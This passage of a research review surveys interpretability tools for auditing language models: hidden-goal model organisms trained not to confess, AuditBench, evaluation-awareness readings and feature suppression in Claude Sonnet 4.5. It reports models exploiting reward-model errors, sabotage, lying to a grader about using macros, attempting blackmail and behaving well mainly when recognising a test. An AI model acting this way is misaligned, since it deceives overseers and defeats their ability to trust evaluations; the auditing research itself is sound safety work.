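Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and that few involved values. In one that did, an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold" led a model to help an employee secretly bypass a safety review. They add that auditors tend to study more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, and that a model may represent such behaviour more distinctly.

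Anyone could also get the answers in these experiments by sampling the model, so nobody would need an internal reading to find them. Auditors use the tools when no such answer is available. The study is therefore a proxy for the real task, but it is hard to see how to score explanations of behaviour without cases where the right answer is known.

Auditors often want to know what a model believed. For example, Anthropic concludes in its system cards that a model saw bypassing its permissions as a legitimate strategy. Recognising a belief could be useful even if it does not help predict the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues reply that such conclusions usually imply a counterfactual. The model's belief that the bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without that belief. They say causal claims based on these tools should count only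 as suggestive evidence.

This reply is convincing for claims about why a model acted, but less so for a tool that alerts an auditor to a possibility nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues also examined this second use. They took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, such as a model replying in Russian to an English prompt, and described them to two older Claude models without giving the cause. For every behaviour, each model included the cause found with the NLA among its first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. Four cases are few, but they suggest that a capable model can often come up with the right hypothesis without seeing any activations.

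### Where activations added something

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) compares ways of predicting, from a model's reasoning, whether its final answer will be unsafe. A linear probe on the activations did best, with an F1 score of about 70 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms). Classifiers that read the reasoning scored about 50, partly because harmful-looking reasoning did not always lead to a harmful answer. Human readers and GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe. Because a probe learns from labelled examples, some of its lead over human readers and GPT-4.1 may come from training rather than from access to activations.

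Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* by training every monitor the same way. Four open models judged who was in the wrong in personal disputes after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitors, small trained additions to each model, predicted whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Some monitors read the activations from the original conversation, while others read the same model's activations as it processed a paraphrase or the same text in a different format.

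Monitors with the original activations did best on all four models, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. Their lead was often larger on disputes where paraphrasing the question changed what the model would have said without the hint. The alternatives also used the model's activations, so the experiment measures the benefit of using the original computation, not the benefit of activations over text alone. CHIVE might have missed a benefit this small, since similar comparisons in the same paper have margins of error of about 0.02.

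Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack information about causes or current tools fail to extract it. An experiment by Denamganaï supports the second explanation in at least one setting. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The hint sometimes changed the model's answer, but at other times the model would have given the same answer without it. Because the transcripts look alike either way, Denamganaï also ran each question without the hint to distinguish the two cases.

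A linear probe at the token just before the answer distinguished the two cases with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87. The hints that changed an answer all pointed to wrong options, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting whether the hinted option was right. But on general-knowledge questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint, where this shortcut fails, the probe still scored 0.84 (95 percent interval 0.67 to 0.96). The activations contained information about the cause, but the NLAs' descriptions did not convey it. None of the 1,095 descriptions at that token mentioned a hint, and a judge who read them did little better than one who read descriptions of other activations.

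### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model saw one of its own conversations, followed by a claim that a certain edit would change what it did, and learned to answer "Yes" or "No".

The researchers tested whether this ability carried over to new situations by asking the models whether removing a hint would change their answer, a kind of question the training had not targeted. The table shows how often each model answered "Yes" before and after training.

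| Model and task | Hint had changed the answer | Hint had made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, personal disputes | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, personal disputes | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the smaller model said "Yes" to almost everything. Training taught it to tell many of the cases apart. The larger model also improved but still missed most of the hints that had changed its answer. On new CHIVE claims, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used the pipeline to make training data for another model, Qwen3.6-27B.

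The improvement does not seem to come from access to the model's internal state. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen on the claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. The training apparently taught them general patterns in how a model behaves, which another model can learn from the same records.

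Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models' predictions worse, because the explanations were often specific, confident and wrong.

### Options that a model did not choose

A transcript shows what a model did but not which alternatives it represented before acting. An auditor might want to know whether a model that answered honestly had considered lying. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for information about rejected options in the activations of Gemma-4-31B, using an abstract task with a known answer.

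Each prompt described a small network of arbitrarily named points. Gemma had to choose between two branches, A and B, each a chain of points ending in a reward. The probe used Gemma's activation just before the answer to predict which of six candidates was the second point on the branch Gemma was about to reject. Sion created a second version of each network by changing the rejected branch, and counted a success only if the probe was right on both versions. Random guessing would have a success rate of 1/6 × 1/6, or about 0.028.

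Across 293 pairs, the probe succeeded at a rate of 0.020, no better than chance. A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and Gemma's choice, but no activations, reached 0.195. Without this baseline, it would have been easy to overestimate how hard the task was to solve from the text.

Gemma may have represented the rejected branch even though the probe failed to detect it. The probe matched the activation to a fixed representation of each point's name, and it could not reliably identify even names printed in the prompt. Other probes could easily read Gemma's choice from the same activations, so the failure was at least partly due to the probe itself.

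A better probe, which used Gemma's activations at the names themselves, succeeded on up to 69 percent of pairs in exploratory tests. But each network had only two points at the second step, one per branch, so a probe could identify the chosen point and find the other by elimination. A control that used this method scored 82 percent.

Sion then redesigned the task so that the rejected branch split into two paths, only one of which led to a reward. Swapping the two paths changed the right answer without changing Gemma's choice or the list of names. The new probe identified a named point on the chosen branch 89 percent of the time, so it could detect some relevant information. For the rejected branch, it was right 52.1 percent of the time, not reliably better than the 50 percent expected by chance (p = 0.18). When the rules that differed came before the names in the prompt, so that the activations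 at the names could reflect them, accuracy rose to 70.3 percent. Whether a probe finds information about a rejected option can therefore depend on where in the text the activations come from.

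## Do internal readings help auditors find values a model was trained to hide?

Internal readings have helped auditors find hidden values, but mostly in models whose training made those values easy to find, and well-designed prompts have often worked better. Most of the evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known behaviour or goal so that they can check each method's findings against it. They can't do this with an ordinary model, because when auditors find nothing wrong, nobody can tell whether the model is harmless or the auditors missed something.

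### The first auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model organism that later studies have reused. Its hidden goal concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to give answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a second AI model that imitates human judgements. It makes mistakes, so a chatbot could learn to aim for high scores instead of good answers.

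The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. In one, reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented the mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit mistakes outside those 47. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the documents' claim that reward models score them highly, so Anthropic concludes that the model does whatever it believes reward models favour. The model readily admitted this at first, so the researchers also trained it never to reveal its reasons.

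Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this training. After an open-ended period, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain it and list other behaviours with the same cause. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. The three that could search a sample of the data gave the right answer, and the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed.

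Some of the auditors' methods used only text. They asked the model to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also used prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the model's answer. This sometimes led it to reveal that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder and found the crucial evidence in just 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and searched the active features until they found one for reward-model mistakes. The passages that most activated this feature came from the invented documents. All three successful teams made their breakthrough by finding those documents, because anyone who had them could compile the full list.

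Anthropic then checked whether the SAE had revealed something the model was hiding. A semantic search tool, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the same documents when given the same sentence. So the SAE may have done little more than match one text about misbehaving AI with another.

A second test favoured the SAE over text search. When the researchers used the chocolate omelette recipe to search the data, they found only more recipes. But SAE features for reward-model mistakes were active while the model wrote the recipe, and switching these features on and off showed that they caused it to add the chocolate.

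Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the results of only four teams. It also notes that a real model's problems may not trace back to a small set of documents.

### AI agents audit the same model

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the hidden goal. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to AI agents with tools for chatting, searching the training data and reading activations. A single agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. Semantic search and interpretability tools were both key to finding the goal. However, the researchers had used this model while developing the agents, so the rates may be too high.

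Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model organism's own data, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The first SAE may have helped partly because it let them look up the incriminating text.

In May 2026, they repeated the audit with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a new sparse autoencoder (SAE), both trained only on generic text. Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without seeing any training data. The SAE did not reliably help, whether or not agents could search the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and applied the NLA to activations throughout the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases.

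This is the best result so far for internal readings of a concealed goal, but it is unclear how much of it came from the activations. The NLA's verbaliser began as a copy of the model organism, so its own weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training bringing out this hidden knowledge. If so, the NLA worked partly by training a copy of the model to reveal what it had learned to hide. That would still be useful to an auditor, but weaker evidence that the tool can read values in general.

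The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases, such as a preference for chocolate, but not reward models. The same researchers used that later depth when they tested NLAs on other Claude models, so their usual choice would have missed the root cause. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and training NLAs for several layers would take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning stage for a single NLA on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

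NLAs mainly helped agents explain behaviours they had already noticed, and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, the NLA was unnecessary and almost a distraction, because they found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The NLA did help when agents could search all the training data. They then looked mostly in the later stages, apparently because they expected the problem to come from there.

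These results cannot be compared with the earlier 13 and 42 percent because the grading rubric changed. The researchers found that the earlier rubric gave too little credit to reports that relied on evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. The change is reasonable, since the earlier rubric favoured evidence from training data. The auditing model and its software were also different.

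### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, to compare auditing tools on more than one hidden goal. Some amount to values, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a concern for animals so strong that the model withholds information from users who might harm them. Others are habits, such as inventing citations.

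The researchers made four versions of the model for each behaviour by combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of discouraging confession. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an AI called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, and the researchers then told the model that it was PRISM-4.

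Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this stage, transcript-trained models confessed about 9 percent of the time and document-trained models about 51 percent. They used two methods to discourage confession. One trained a model on conversations with the confessions edited out. The other, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and reduced the two rates to about 1 and 2 percent.

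An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Black-box tools used only the model's text, while white-box tools read or changed its activations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
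|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside a conversation, and in user sampling it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Both methods get around its training on what to say as the assistant. The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent and ran them all, which the researchers call scaffolding.

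The white-box tools included two kinds of steering, an SAE, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which converts activations from an intermediate layer into the words they would predict. How much they helped depended heavily on how the model was trained. The table shows how many percentage points these five tools added, on average, to the success rate of chat alone.

| How researchers implanted the behaviour | Confessions edited out | KTO |
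|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | About 0 | −3.8 |

White-box tools therefore helped only where the audit was easiest. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful, while the SAE and the logit lens added little. But the best black-box tool also worked much better on document-trained models. Text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of audits of the two document-trained groups, which leaves an average of about 31 percent for the transcript-trained models. The document-trained models had learned from raw text, so asking them to continue raw text may have been an unusually good way to bring out what they had learned. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

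An individual reading could still make a large difference. In a document-trained model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, chat alone revealed the bias in 1 of 16 runs. Adding the SAE raised this to 8, because features about AI governance led the agent to ask the right questions. With activation oracles, it was 14. But text completion and prefilling with the helper each reached 15, so the agent did not need the activations. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. User sampling revealed this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

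### Good evidence, poor use of it

Some tools produced relevant evidence when tested alone but did not improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that agents underused the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper, the agent never used text completion. Other tools misled agents. Steering models toward honesty often led them to confess to faults they did not have, and agents spent their time investigating these false confessions.

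Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Agents misinterpreted black-box evidence too. Summaries of test conversations described one model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

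AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with the agent's skill in using it, and a more capable agent might learn more from the same activations. The set-up may also have disadvantaged white-box tools. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour that appears only in certain situations. The agents with NLAs could first get the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the activations from that response.

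*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a trained addition to a model that makes the model report behaviours it has learned. An agent with this adapter did substantially better on AuditBench than agents with any earlier black-box or white-box tool, although the adapter's training had not included models resembling those in the benchmark. With suitable training, a self-report can therefore reveal more than existing ways of reading activations, even in models trained not to confess.

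### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors have more to work with if they also have the model from before the suspicious training. Shone and Dunlap compared the two versions neuron by neuron in open models. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's layers, and it adds

a·v

to the residual stream, where v is a fixed list of numbers and a is how strongly the neuron responds to the current text. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, this makes each neuron a kind of steering vector that the model applies to itself in certain contexts. Unlike SAEs and probes, neurons need no extra training or labelled examples.

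The tested models had three kinds of hidden behaviour. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a specific trigger. Others had emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Others had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a preference from data that seem unrelated to it, such as a love of cats from lists of numbers. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Subliminal learning is a particularly useful test because the training data would show an auditor only numbers, whereas reading the training data was crucial in the first auditing game.

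In other tests, the neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their main advantages for audits are therefore that they are simple and don't need labels.

Such comparisons can also use the weights alone. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents a method that keeps only the main direction of change in each table of weights, on the theory that the implanted behaviour lies there. The method greatly improved audits of AuditBench's document-trained models, but results for the transcript-trained ones stayed near the baseline. Comparing only the two models' next-token predictions worked equally well, so access to the weights gave no clear advantage.

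### Why the results differ

A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 learns a verbal description of its behaviour, and an auditing tool can succeed by recovering that description. A model trained on transcripts learns to act in a certain way and may have no such description. This would explain why so many black-box and white-box tools do better on document-trained models. It also makes the NLA agents' success harder to interpret, because the model they audited had learned about its own biases from a fictional academic paper, and a tool that finds a model's knowledge about a value may not find the value itself.

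Training a model not to confess matters because it makes the easiest method, asking the model, less effective. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent using black-box tools tended to be more successful at finding a model's implanted bias when the model stated that bias more readily (a correlation of 0.79). In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested models that were trained to sabotage Anthropic but not trained to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models.

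Internal readings should be most valuable when a model gives no honest account of itself. *Pando* (2026) tested this by training models to make decisions according to known rules and varying whether they explained their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. When they were missing or misleading, a white-box method that traces a decision back to the parts of the input that influenced it did better than prompting, but most other white-box methods still failed. In AuditBench, however, white-box tools lost their advantage on the models trained most strongly not to confess, so activations are not always the better source when a model conceals its values.

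### Are implanted values like natural ones?

Most model organisms get their hidden behaviour from a short burst of training on a single theme. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this leaves a trace even when the model reads something unrelated. The researchers gave random web text to the original model and the retrained one, and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

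δ = average of (h after training − h before training)

They did this for 33 model organisms. Adding δ to a model's activations while it wrote made it produce text like its training data. For instance, a model that had learned false facts about baking wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as an agent that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

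The researchers suspect that the model overfit, learning to represent the theme all the time because every training example shared it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes also weakened the implanted behaviour. A value that develops over the whole of training might leave no such trace, so the tools might work less well in a real audit than on these model organisms.

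Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters by implanting the same behaviours in different ways. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the quirk were therefore unlikely to come from how often the model showed it.

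In the most realistic method, the researchers edited part of the preference data from a model's normal assistant training, so it learned the quirk along with everything else. Activation oracles led an investigator to the right quirk in these models 10.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 41.1 percent across all the directly trained models. The researchers also trained clean "student" models on the answers of "teacher" models that already had a quirk. The oracles' success rate was 16.3 percent for the students, and only 5.6 percent when the teacher had learned its quirk through direct preference optimisation. One possible reason is that the students saw only the teacher's ordinary answers, not the unnatural text it was trained on.

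Adding unrelated training data did not reliably make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This contrasts with the earlier finding that mixing in such data removes most of the trace, so a mixed training set does not guarantee a realistic test.

The models in this study had only about a billion parameters, and their quirks were much simpler than a hidden goal. Even the most realistic training method changed only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, because they would become more entangled with everything else the model learns. The best results also generally required the original model for comparison, and when a value arises gradually, there may be no clear "before" version of the model.

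But natural values could be easier to find in some ways. Developers do not normally train a model to deny its values, although Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows that training can discourage disclosure. A value that affects many decisions might also have a clearer representation than a quirk about submarines. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether success with implanted behaviours carries over to natural ones, and their study of mostly natural behaviours found no benefit from the tools.

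Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced one unintended behaviour to its source. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the other language well before the model began its answer, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples. However, the model had not been trained to conceal this behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues found that older Claude models could often guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

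## Can internal readings show that a behavioural test is misleading?

Internal readings can show that a model has probably recognised a test, so its good behaviour on that test is weaker evidence of its values. These readings have not yet shown how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

Suppose a model recognises a test in a share a of its runs. It misbehaves at rate m₁ in those runs and at rate m₀ in the others. The test then measures

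misbehaviour rate = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀

If a model recognises the test in 90 percent of runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 20 percent of the others, the test shows a misbehaviour rate of only 2 percent. In similar situations in ordinary use, where the model would rarely think it was being tested, the rate would be close to 20 percent. If the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it recognises the test, recognition doesn't distort the result, however common it is. Researchers therefore need to know both how often a model recognises a test and whether recognising it changes what the model does.

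Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of three kinds of extreme scenario, in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model's system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, explains that Haiku often said it was being tested. Anthropic expected that Haiku also recognised many tests without saying so, and did not trust the results to represent real situations.

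A test can also mislead when the model does not recognise it as a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. The model may have learned how to act in one kind of scenario without any broader change in its values, which a reading of evaluation awareness would not reveal.

### Checking a reading of a belief that nobody can observe

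In one run of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test. But the natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such descriptions by changing three things that should make a model more or less likely to suspect a test, and seeing whether the NLA's readings changed accordingly. For each transcript, they took the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. Another model graded the NLA's descriptions, and they counted the model as aware in that transcript if at least one description referred to a test.

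The grader had to distinguish descriptions that recognised a test from those that only described a format. "A complex GPQA-style question", which names a well-known set of science questions, counted as awareness, while "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent of them.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. The NLA indicated test awareness in 2 of 50 transcripts (4 percent) from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers took this rate as an approximate noise level. The NLA's rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Opus never said it was being tested. Stated awareness exceeded 5 percent only in the blackmail scenario.

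The 5 percent line is less secure than it looks. Two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. Counting a transcript on the strength of a single token also magnifies errors. If the NLA wrongly referred to a test at one token in 1,000, the share of transcripts it flagged would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percent. A result slightly above the line on one evaluation therefore means little. Some of the awareness also has little to do with values. On a set of programming tasks called SWE-bench, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, but a model that recognises a familiar coding problem need not suspect that anyone is testing its ethics.

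The researchers then took Opus's activations on a prompt stating that it was in a test, subtracted its activations on a matched prompt without that statement, and steered the model with the resulting vector. Adding the vector raised the NLA's rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This happened even on two question-and-answer benchmarks where Opus never said it was being tested. However, they added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have described the added vector whether or not the model's belief changed.

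For the last manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The NLA's rate stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. This was the expected direction, but anyone who read both prompts would also have judged the rewritten one less likely to be a test. The experiment therefore supports the claim that NLAs detect something related to evaluation awareness, but does not establish that they detect it better than a reader of the transcript could.

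The blackmail scenario gave a less favourable result. Opus often stated its suspicion, and the NLA showed awareness less often than Opus stated it. Sampling explains part of this. If a statement takes up 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60 percent of the time. But the NLA also showed no sign of awareness at tokens right next to the statements.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. They do not treat the rates as calibrated. A rate of 20 percent does not mean that Opus believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time.

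An easier method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but point out that the question could lead the model to connect clues it had not connected while answering. They think an NLA has less opportunity to do this because it receives one activation at a time. That is a reasonable argument for reading the activations, but the NLA can also miss what the model has already worked out, as it did when it failed to report what Opus itself had stated.

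### False details in the descriptions

An NLA's false statements, which researchers call confabulations, are a particular problem here because a language model could plausibly generate "the model suspects a test" when it isn't true. In one example, the input was a passage about Korean historical records, and the NLA's output wrongly stated that the passage mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

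The researchers tried to identify false claims with the reconstructor. They deleted one claim at a time from a description and measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. They therefore use another method to check the NLA's descriptions.

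In one test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 ignored the tool's output and reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. They then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, and confirmed that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool. This supports the NLA's account of where the answer came from, but it is weaker evidence about whether Opus meant to deceive.

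NLAs have also picked up apparent reasoning about graders, which could make a training score misleading. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts in a program. It used one anyway and added a line to the script saying it had not. The NLA described the line as an attempt to mislead the grader, although Mythos Preview had written nothing about doing so.

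Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a simpler case to test whether such readings capture something the model uses. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, while the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and had the reconstructor turn both the original and edited versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activations at one token of the system prompt, Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

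This is better evidence than a plausible description, because when the edit changed the stated reward, the model's choice changed to match. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment tested a belief about rewards, so it does not confirm the NLA's readings of evaluation awareness.

### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

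If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, it should behave worse when it can't recognise one. Anthropic tried this before it released Sonnet 4.5. The researchers compared versions of the model from different points in its training, and Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger. When the researchers suppressed such features, Sonnet said much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

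In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), Sonnet ran an industrial operation. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept maximising production after learning that it was helping to contaminate a river with arsenic, and it described the effect on people's health as a manageable trade-off.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that overall misbehaviour rose from 0 percent before suppression to roughly 8 percent after it. The most effective method was a steering vector built from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which did better than SAE features. The researchers consider this a success for interpretability because the ordinary tests could no longer measure the model's alignment.

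They also describe Sonnet as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic is more cautious, noting that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, with no strategy involved. Both accounts predict that suppressing this recognition will increase misbehaviour, so the experiment cannot show which is correct. The difference matters for judging the model's values, because a model that needs reminding is less worrying than one that hides its intentions from testers.

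Suppressing these features may also have changed more than the model's recognition that it was being tested. Google DeepMind identifies this as a core difficulty of such experiments. For example, a feature for "fake or suspicious content" could help a model notice fraud in a real email, so suppressing it might lead the model to misbehave simply because it missed the fraud. Steering can also push activations outside their natural range, as Grant and colleagues showed for other interventions.

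Anthropic therefore looked at natural variation, without steering. It ran an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of 100 honeypots, which are scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. It used an earlier version because the final one would have produced too few runs without stated awareness to analyse. Among the runs without stated awareness, the activity of four features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. The predictions were weaker still when the researchers measured the features on the prompt alone.

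These features therefore explain little of why Sonnet misbehaved in one run and not in another. They could still affect misbehaviour more than this suggests, because a feature that is equally active in every run might reduce misbehaviour in all of them without explaining why the runs differ.

Even with suppression, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and usually better. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model also improved in parts of the assessment where it could not have known it was being tested. So the score of zero probably overstated how well the model behaves, but much of the improvement over earlier models seems real.

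### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic studied Sonnet 4.5 again with a new tool. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the research, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the details. The research starts from a theory that only a small part of the brain's activity enters a shared "workspace", where it is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The researchers looked for activations that do a similar job in a language model, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

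Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation h makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later:

word probabilities = softmax( W · LN( J·h ) )

W and LN are the same as in the last step of the model's computation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. J is a table of how much a small change in h changes the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. The researchers averaged J over many positions in 1,000 texts so that it reflects what h generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in one text. The logit lens is similar but leaves out J, which makes it unreliable in earlier layers.

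The result is a ranked list of words for each token and layer, which covers only part of what the model computes. The directions for these words never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions did. The researchers warn that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might not appear in the list. The basic version also has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to write.

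Researchers applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 as it read the blackmail scenario. The words the lens listed included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then deleted the directions for 28 words and word fragments that suggest an artificial situation, such as "scenario", "mock" and "simulation". Sonnet stated that it was in a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none of 180. In most runs it still refused, and reasoned that blackmail was wrong regardless of its situation.

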